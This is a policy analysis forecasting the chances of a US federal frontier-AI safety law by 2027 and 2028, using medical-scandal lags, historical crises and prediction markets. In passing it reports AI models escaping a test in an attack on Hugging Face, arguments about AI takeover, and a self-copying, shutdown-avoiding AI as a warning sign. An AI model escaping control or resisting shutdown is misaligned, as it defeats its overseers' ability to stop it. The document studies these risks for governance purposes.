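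After thalidomide, Congress could strengthen an existing drug regulator, but the United States has no agency that approves frontier AI models, and officials disagree about whether to create one. In July 2026 the outgoing White House AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, ruled out formal licensing, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). Two weeks later, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) described plans for an independent body that would vet models with help from industry. It would be based on Finra, the private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers.

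Outside the White House, Gadinis also preferred independent standards and audits to a regulator under the president's control (*Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, 2026). Senator Maria Cantwell's framework would involve the federal government in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). Such disagreement should make legislation take longer to enact.

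A new agency would also need staff. The American aviation regulator employs more than 1,400 people to certify aircraft, but *Certified Safe* cites a survey in which only about 5% of people with doctorates in AI worked for government. Europe's shortage of notified bodies shows how a lack of staff can lengthen the application lag. The FDA has experience with AI in medical devices. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) praises the agency's power to recall and correct these devices, but notes that the FDA has authorised none based on generative AI, the technology behind chatbots.

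**International competition.** A country that reviewed drugs slowly got some medicines late, but it did not fall behind a military rival. *Certified Safe* treats the American lead over China in AI as a matter of national security and accepts that approval must not slow developers enough to lose it. Opponents of an AI law can therefore argue that the delay it causes is dangerous, which should lengthen the enactment lag. Rules against theft or foreign misuse are an exception, since fear of a rival is a reason to adopt them quickly.

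**The speed of progress.** Rapid progress in AI could shorten the enactment lag by producing new incidents before the public has forgotten the last one. But a law may also be out of date by the time it passes. *Certified Safe* reports that the computing power used to train models had grown more than fourfold a year since 2017. If it grew fourfold a year, the largest training runs would become about 14 times larger in 23 months, the median lag for the five medical laws.

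Technical progress also makes an AI law harder to apply. A threshold based on computing power would soon miss dangerous models, because developers keep getting the same abilities from less computing. *Certified Safe* estimated in 2024 that a model with the abilities expected at one proposed threshold would cost over $150 million to train, but only $1 million by 2028. A regulator would have to lower the threshold to catch such models, and might then have far too many to review.

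Reviews also take time. The FDA's median review time for a new drug fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022. Even 11 months is about as long as any AI company's lead over its competitors, according to *Certified Safe*, although most experiments on a model take much less time than a clinical trial.

On balance, these differences suggest a longer delay for frontier AI than for medicines. The exception would be an AI disaster that looked like a medical one, with many identifiable victims and one obvious product to blame.

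### The dispute over warning shots

Many specialists in AI policy expect serious rules only after a disaster. They think losing control of an AI system sounds too much like science fiction for most politicians to act before one happens. A few say they hope for a warning shot, which others find callous.

Some campaigners argue that a disaster teaches people little unless they already know how to interpret it. Suppose an AI program running intensive-care equipment let several thousand patients die to reduce costs. One hospital might blame a power cut and another a faulty software update, while some relatives might suspect murder. By the time investigators found the real cause, much of the public would have lost interest. The long delay in detecting thalidomide's harms suggests that such confusion is realistic.

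*If Anyone Builds It* gives COVID-19 as an example of a wasted warning. Scientists still disagree about whether the virus escaped from a laboratory. That possibility alone might have led governments to ban experiments that make viruses more dangerous, but as of August 2025 this research was continuing with few restrictions. Governments can also use a disaster to pursue a goal that has little to do with it. After 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which some American officials had wanted to do beforehand.

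In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups cited the incidents of summer 2026 when they asked for binding government safety standards, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further.

A more pessimistic view is that people may not survive any disaster clear enough to serve as a warning. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that an AI system capable of killing everyone would not make a clumsy attempt first. Any disaster that people survived would therefore involve a weaker system, and developers could draw the wrong lesson from it. For example, if a terrorist tricked a model into helping make a biological weapon, developers might say that a more intelligent model would have recognized the trick.

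This argument assumes that AI will not pass through a stage in which it can do serious damage and still be stopped. The July attack is some evidence for such a stage, because the models escaped from their test and Hugging Face stopped them. It does not show whether people could stop a more capable model.

Others argue that governments do not need a warning, because this danger threatens the people in power. Most past disasters were unlikely to kill politicians, so they could wait to act. If they understood that a single AI accident might kill them, they would treat it like a possible war. Supporters of this view note that governments understood the power of nuclear weapons before the first explosion. But those governments responded by building the weapons, and after 1945 the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted disarmament but could not agree on the details. The EU's AI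 Act and California's SB 53 are better evidence that legislators can act before a disaster, though neither law requires developers to get permission before releasing a model.

### Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and the ozone hole

A comparison of four well-known crises offers some evidence on what turns a warning into action. It covers international agreements, which are usually harder to reach than national laws. The cases were chosen to be well documented, distinct, familiar from debates about AI, and varied in how much cooperation followed.

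| Crisis | Institution already in place | Cause and harm | Solution available | International result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Clear cause; very little radiation escaped | Reforms within the United States | No treaty |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | IAEA, with the Soviet Union as a member | Fallout from one reactor spread across Europe | IAEA staff who could draft treaties | Two treaties within five months |
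| Ozone hole, 1985 | UN Environment Programme | Scientists had suspected certain chemicals since 1974; worldwide risk | Profitable substitutes | Montreal Protocol, 1987 |
| COVID-19 | World Health Organization | Disputed origin; worldwide harm | Vaccines, which rich countries bought first | Treaty in 2025, without the United States |

Governments agreed fastest when a trusted institution already existed, the cause was clear, the harm crossed borders, their interests were compatible and someone had a solution ready. After Chernobyl, the IAEA could bring both sides of the Cold War together because the Soviet Union was already a member. It drafted treaties on warning other countries about nuclear accidents and providing help afterwards, and these took less time than any of the five medical laws.

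The chemical industry opposed limits on ozone-destroying products for ten years but stopped once DuPont, a leading manufacturer, had substitutes to sell, as Stigler's theory would predict.

Existing institutions and ready solutions also mattered in the medical cases. AI has many draft bills, but no international body that, like the IAEA, has both technical staff and the acceptance of rival powers.

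However, four cases cannot show which of five conditions matters most, and choosing familiar cases introduces the same selection bias as it did with the medical scandals. The 2011 Fukushima accident also suggests that the conditions are not sufficient. It received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl, its cause was clear and the IAEA still existed, but governments agreed only on a non-binding plan. They may have seen less need for a new treaty because they already had the two from 1986.

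The Three Mile Island accident changed how American nuclear plants were overseen, although it led to no treaty. The American nuclear regulator tightened its requirements for operator training and emergency planning, and by the end of 1979 the industry had set up its own organisation to inspect plants and compare their performance. After Chernobyl, nuclear operators around the world used that organisation as the model for an international one.

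## Forecasts for frontier AI rules

The United States has about a 13% chance of enacting a binding law on frontier AI safety by 21 July 2027 and about a 37% chance by 21 July 2028. These dates are one and two years after OpenAI identified its models as the source of the attack on Hugging Face. Both figures are rough estimates based on how long regulation took to change after medical scandals, and on several judgements that readers can replace with their own.

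### What would count

The forecast comes true if a bill becomes federal law by the deadline, with the president's signature or over his veto, and meets two conditions:

- It places at least one duty on private companies that develop frontier models, such as publishing a safety plan, passing an audit, reporting incidents or being able to shut a model down.
- The duty is meant to prevent severe harm, and an agency or court can enforce it.

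The duty can take effect after the deadline. A few paragraphs in a larger bill would be enough, and the law does not have to be a response to the attack. Executive orders, voluntary standards, export controls and laws that only override state rules would not count.

Laws on faked images or children's chatbots would not count either. In a question about whether Congress would regulate AI before 2026, the RAND Forecasting Initiative similarly treated the Take It Down Act as a law about publishing content, not about AI systems. Of the bills now in Congress, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act would count. The Stop Rogue AI Act probably would not, because its standards are voluntary for most companies.

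### From five lags to a monthly rate

The five medical laws took 8, 11, 23, 55 and 84 months from disclosure. That is five laws in 181 months, an average rate of 2.8% a month. If this rate stays constant, the chance of a law within *t* months of disclosure is 1 − e^(−rate × *t*). For 12 months, this gives 1 − e^(−0.33), or 28%.

This estimate is too optimistic because it leaves out the scandals that led to no law. Including them would add months of waiting but no laws, which would lower the rate. The result depends heavily on how many such scandals there were.

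| Scandals counted | Laws | Months of waiting | Monthly rate | Within 12 months | Within 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four, with later starting dates and without the Therac-25 | 4 | 90 | 4.4% | 41% | 66% |
| The four with American laws | 4 | 97 | 4.1% | 39% | 63% |
| All five | 5 | 181 | 2.8% | 28% | 48% |
| All five, plus Essure | 5 | 314 | 1.6% | 17% | 32% |
| All five, plus five that each waited 60 months without a law | 5 | 481 | 1.0% | 12% | 22% |
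| All five, plus 20 that each waited 60 months without a law | 5 | 1,381 | 0.4% | 4% | 8% |

The last two rows are hypothetical. The Essure row uses only real cases and includes one failure, the contraceptive coil whose critics have waited 133 months. One failure is probably too few, but a rate that included every obscure recall would be too low for the July attack. The attack was much more prominent than a typical device recall, and members of both parties introduced bills two days after the disclosure. The Essure row is therefore a reasonable starting point, with 1.0% and 2.8% a month as the low and high alternatives.

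A constant rate means a law is as likely in the fortieth month after a scandal as in the fourth. The five laws didn't quite follow this pattern. None passed in the first seven months, two passed within a year, a third passed within two years, and the other two took much longer. Downs and Coffee would expect the rate to fall like this as attention fades. If they are right, a constant rate is somewhat too low for the first two years and too high afterwards. But five cases are too few to fit a more complicated curve.

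Five scandals are also too few to estimate precisely how often a law follows within 12 months. Even if these were the right five, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 10% to 49%.

### Adjusting for Congress in 2027

By 5 December 2026, four and a half months had passed without a law. Assuming a constant rate, this only shortens the time remaining, to seven and a half months before the first deadline and 19 and a half before the second. The other adjustments are based on judgement.

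| Step | Basis | Monthly rate | By 21 July 2027 | By 21 July 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start from the five laws and Essure | Data | 1.6% | 17% | 32% |
| Remove the months already elapsed | Arithmetic | 1.6% | 11% | 27% |
| Pending bills: multiply by 1.5 | Judgement | 2.4% | 16% | 37% |
| No identifiable victims: multiply by 0.75 | Judgement | 1.8% | 13% | 29% |
| New Congress: multiply by 1.5, but only after July 2027 | Judgement | 1.8%, then 2.7% | 13% | 37% |

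The medical cases are weak evidence for a much larger increase for pending bills. The three scandals that broke with a bill pending led to laws at a rate of 7.1% a month, five times the rate for the other two, but this comparison rests on only five cases, and the starting rate already includes those three laws. The AI bills are also less advanced than the drug and device bills that the Senate had passed before the scandals of 1937 and 1974.

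The reduction for victims reflects the main difference between the July attack and a medical scandal, which is that nobody reported an injury. The reduction could be too small. Two months after the attack, Mark Warner, the Democratic senator who had proposed government testing, told the Associated Press, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment". He evidently did not think the attack had been such a moment. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, repeats the remark and reports that members of both parties expected no bill to move.

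The new Congress is the hardest to predict. Democrats will control both chambers from January, and a Quinnipiac poll cited by Newsweek found that 91% of Americans want safety guardrails for AI. Senator Elissa Slotkin has proposed a joint committee of both chambers on AI safety, modelled on the one Congress set up for atomic energy in 1946. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, Klonick and Klaassen, 2026) argues that the elections could bring a federal standard, though not an end to the patchwork of state laws.

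However, most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to get past a filibuster, and President Trump can veto whatever passes. Sponsors will also have to reintroduce their bills. For the first half of 2027 these obstacles roughly cancel the advantages, so the table makes no change until July. The last weeks of the old Congress add very little to the chance of a law. John Kennedy, a Republican senator with a bill of his own, told Everett and Gold that passing an AI bill then would probably be "impossible".

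Applying the same adjustments to the low and high starting rates gives 8% to 21% for the first deadline and 26% to 55% for the second. The judgements behind these adjustments affect the estimates about as much as the starting rate does. The estimate for July 2028 would be 26% if pending bills made no difference and 60% if they tripled the rate.

### Published forecasts and markets

Several websites publish odds on AI legislation. People bet real money on Polymarket and Kalshi, where a contract that pays a dollar if an event happens costs about nine cents when traders think the chance is 9%. Manifold works the same way with play money. Metaculus combines the estimates of volunteer forecasters.

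| Question | Date | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket: "U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?" | Mid-May 2026 | 30% |
| The same | 3 June 2026 | 9% |
| Kalshi: "AI regulation by 2027?" | 3 June 2026 | 17% |
| Manifold: an AI safety statute or executive order in 2026 | May 2026 | 26% |
| Metaculus: the same | Late July 2026 | 21% |
| Metaculus: a law, regulation or executive order requiring safety checks on AI models before 20 January 2029 | August 2025 | 35% |
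| Metaculus: a formal government veto over the deployment of frontier AI before 2028 | 2025 | 10% |
| Manifold: a federal law overriding state AI rules by 3 January 2027 | November 2025 | 38% |

None of these markets matches the question forecast here. Polymarket's rules, which ClearMarket's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027?* reproduces, list bans, limits on training, limits on use and required human oversight, so a law that required only audits and incident reports might not count. Kalshi's rules, in ClearMarket's *Will AI regulation become law by the end of 2026?*, include restrictions on foreign chatbots and some export limits, so a law against one Chinese product could settle the market without imposing any safety duty on American developers.

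Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* is closer because it covers requirements such as safety evaluations and incident reports. It had 820 forecasters in late July, days after the disclosure. But it also counts executive orders, which a president can sign without Congress, so the chance of a statute alone must have been lower than 21%. Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* copies the question and had 34 traders in May.

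Prices in such small markets can move for almost no reason. Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* reports that only about $1,900 was available to trade against when the Polymarket contract stood at 30 cents, so one modest bet could have shifted the price. The Kalshi market had attracted about $7,100 in total by June. Manifold's market *When will a national law be in force in the US* put the chance of a law at 69% before 2029 and 66% before 2030. These cannot both be right, because a later deadline cannot make the event less likely.

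The older long-range forecasts deserve more weight, although they came before the incidents of 2026. Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025) records the 35% estimate for mandatory safety checks by January 2029, which again includes executive orders. That equals a constant chance of about 1.0% a month over 41 months, the same as the low starting rate in the worked forecast. Metaculus' *Will the United States government have formal veto power* (2025) had 72 forecasters, who thought a veto far less likely than safety checks. Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* is about a law that might contain no safety duty.

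All these numbers except the late-July Metaculus figure predate the disclosure, so public forecasts provide little check on the estimates for 2027 and 2028.

### What the law would probably contain

A federal law on frontier AI will probably resemble the modest state bills that passed, which mostly followed what companies already did. The strictest state bills failed. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares the state bills with foreign laws and finds four recurring measures, including a written safety framework that the developer has to update.

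The text will most likely come from the FRONTIER Act or a successor with similar audits and reports. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the longer draft that the act came from the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but he thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode too many state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the override would have lasted three years and that a safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

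In September, Senate negotiators considered a stronger draft that would have made companies demonstrate that they were taking reasonable precautions against harm (Rozen, 2026, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*). It would also have let the government block unsafe models and, like the House draft, would have overridden state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

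Companies are trying to influence how far a power to block AI models would reach. In October, Politico reported that Anthropic was privately circulating its own bill. The bill would let the government block a model only if it risked more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic pitches Congress on when Washington could block a frontier AI model* (2026). A leading company drafting the limits on its own regulator is consistent with Stigler's theory of regulation. But the proposal also shows that at least one developer can accept some power of this kind.

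The chances below are judgements and assume that a qualifying law passes. The delays run from the day it is signed.

| Provision | Chance that the law includes it | Likely delay before it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plans and incident reports | 85% | 6 to 12 months |
| Override of at least some state rules | 70% | Possibly none |
| Independent audits or tests | 60% | 18 months to 4 years |
| A working way to shut a model down | 40% | 1 to 2 years |
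| Government power to block a model | 30% | 1 to 3 years |

Multiplying the last chance by the 37% for any law gives about 11% for a federal power to block models by July 2028.

Safety plans and reports will probably come first because California already requires them from the largest developers. New York gave companies about a year after its law was signed before its duties began, and Illinois allowed longer for its audits. The four-year upper limit comes from the medical laws, whose later duties typically took that long to start.

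Audits also need agreed evaluation methods. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that there are none for loss of control, or even for a model's ability to help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. Under the federal framework it reviews, a government centre would develop the methods later, together with the companies being tested. The institute expects this to take several years. Its main worry is that if the framework overrode state laws at once and the federal duties came later, developers would have fewer binding rules in the meantime than they have today.

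The override is therefore the provision most worth debating. A compromise might keep each state's law in force until the matching federal duty applies, which would remove most of the institute's objection.

### What would change experts' minds

Few researchers have studied what evidence would change people's views about AI risk. In one study, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues brought together people who were worried about an AI catastrophe and people who were sceptical of one. They looked for future events that would bring the two groups' views closer. The most important was an independent evaluator finding that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. This would have raised the sceptics' estimate of the chance of catastrophe only from 0.1% to 1%. A series of AI disasters that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion in damage would have raised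 their estimate to 0.25%.

These results suggest that a warning shot may not settle the argument among experts. They are much weaker evidence about how Congress would react. A senator can vote to require incident reports without believing in a risk of extinction, and 100,000 deaths would create enormous political pressure whatever the sceptics concluded. A similar study of legislators and their staff would be more useful for forecasting laws, but nobody seems to have published one.

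### Signs to watch

The number of AI bills introduced is a poor guide to whether Congress will pass one. Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that members had introduced dozens by mid-September, but none became law that autumn. News of momentum can also mislead. On 10 September, Gold (2026) wrote in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a bill the following week. Within a week, she and Everett wrote that action before the elections was very unlikely.

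A vote by a full chamber would be much stronger evidence. If the House or Senate passed a qualifying bill before the end of 2027, the estimate for July 2028 should rise to about 60%, but not much higher, because the Senate passed a device bill in 1974 that then died in the House. A public promise from Trump to sign a particular bill would raise the estimate nearly as much, because it would remove the threat of a veto and make it easier for Republicans to vote yes. An agreement on state laws between the bill's sponsors and Ted Lieu would also raise it nearly as much.

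In September, Senator John Kennedy asked for unanimous consent to pass his bill on emergency AI shutdowns. A single objection was enough to stop it, and his fellow Republican Rand Paul objected (Touchberry (2026), in *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*). The failure is weaker evidence against a law than it looks, because it does not show how many senators would have voted for the bill.

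A new incident could change the estimate more than anything Congress does. *AI risks are here* (Bracy, 2026) describes a conference panel on which shocks might lead to regulation. Simon MacDougall, who led the discussion, said that the biggest event is not always the one that matters, because timing, press coverage and combinations of events also count. The panel considered cyberattacks, harm to children, and failures of infrastructure such as banking. An AI-driven attack that shut hospitals or emptied bank accounts would have victims reporters could interview, and could double the monthly rate. Harm to children might produce a law even faster, but probably one about chatbots, which would not count here and might use up some of the time Congress has for AI.

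Other developments would lower the estimate. If no law has passed by 21 July 2027, the chance of one by July 2028 falls from 37% to 28%, only because less time remains. If no committee has approved a bill by then, 20% would be more reasonable. An executive order with binding rules, or an industry body that tests models, could make a statute seem less urgent, as Britain's voluntary drug committee may have done in the 1960s.

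The companies' position could raise or lower the estimate. In September the heads of several leading developers called for a slower pace, and Rahm Emanuel, a former White House chief of staff, told the Associated Press that he had never seen an industry ask to be regulated. If those companies endorse a specific bill with audits and penalties, a law becomes more likely. If they support regulation in general but oppose every bill that would bind them, their statements should not raise the estimate. Thomas Massie, a Republican leaving the House, expects the second outcome because technology companies help pay for election campaigns.
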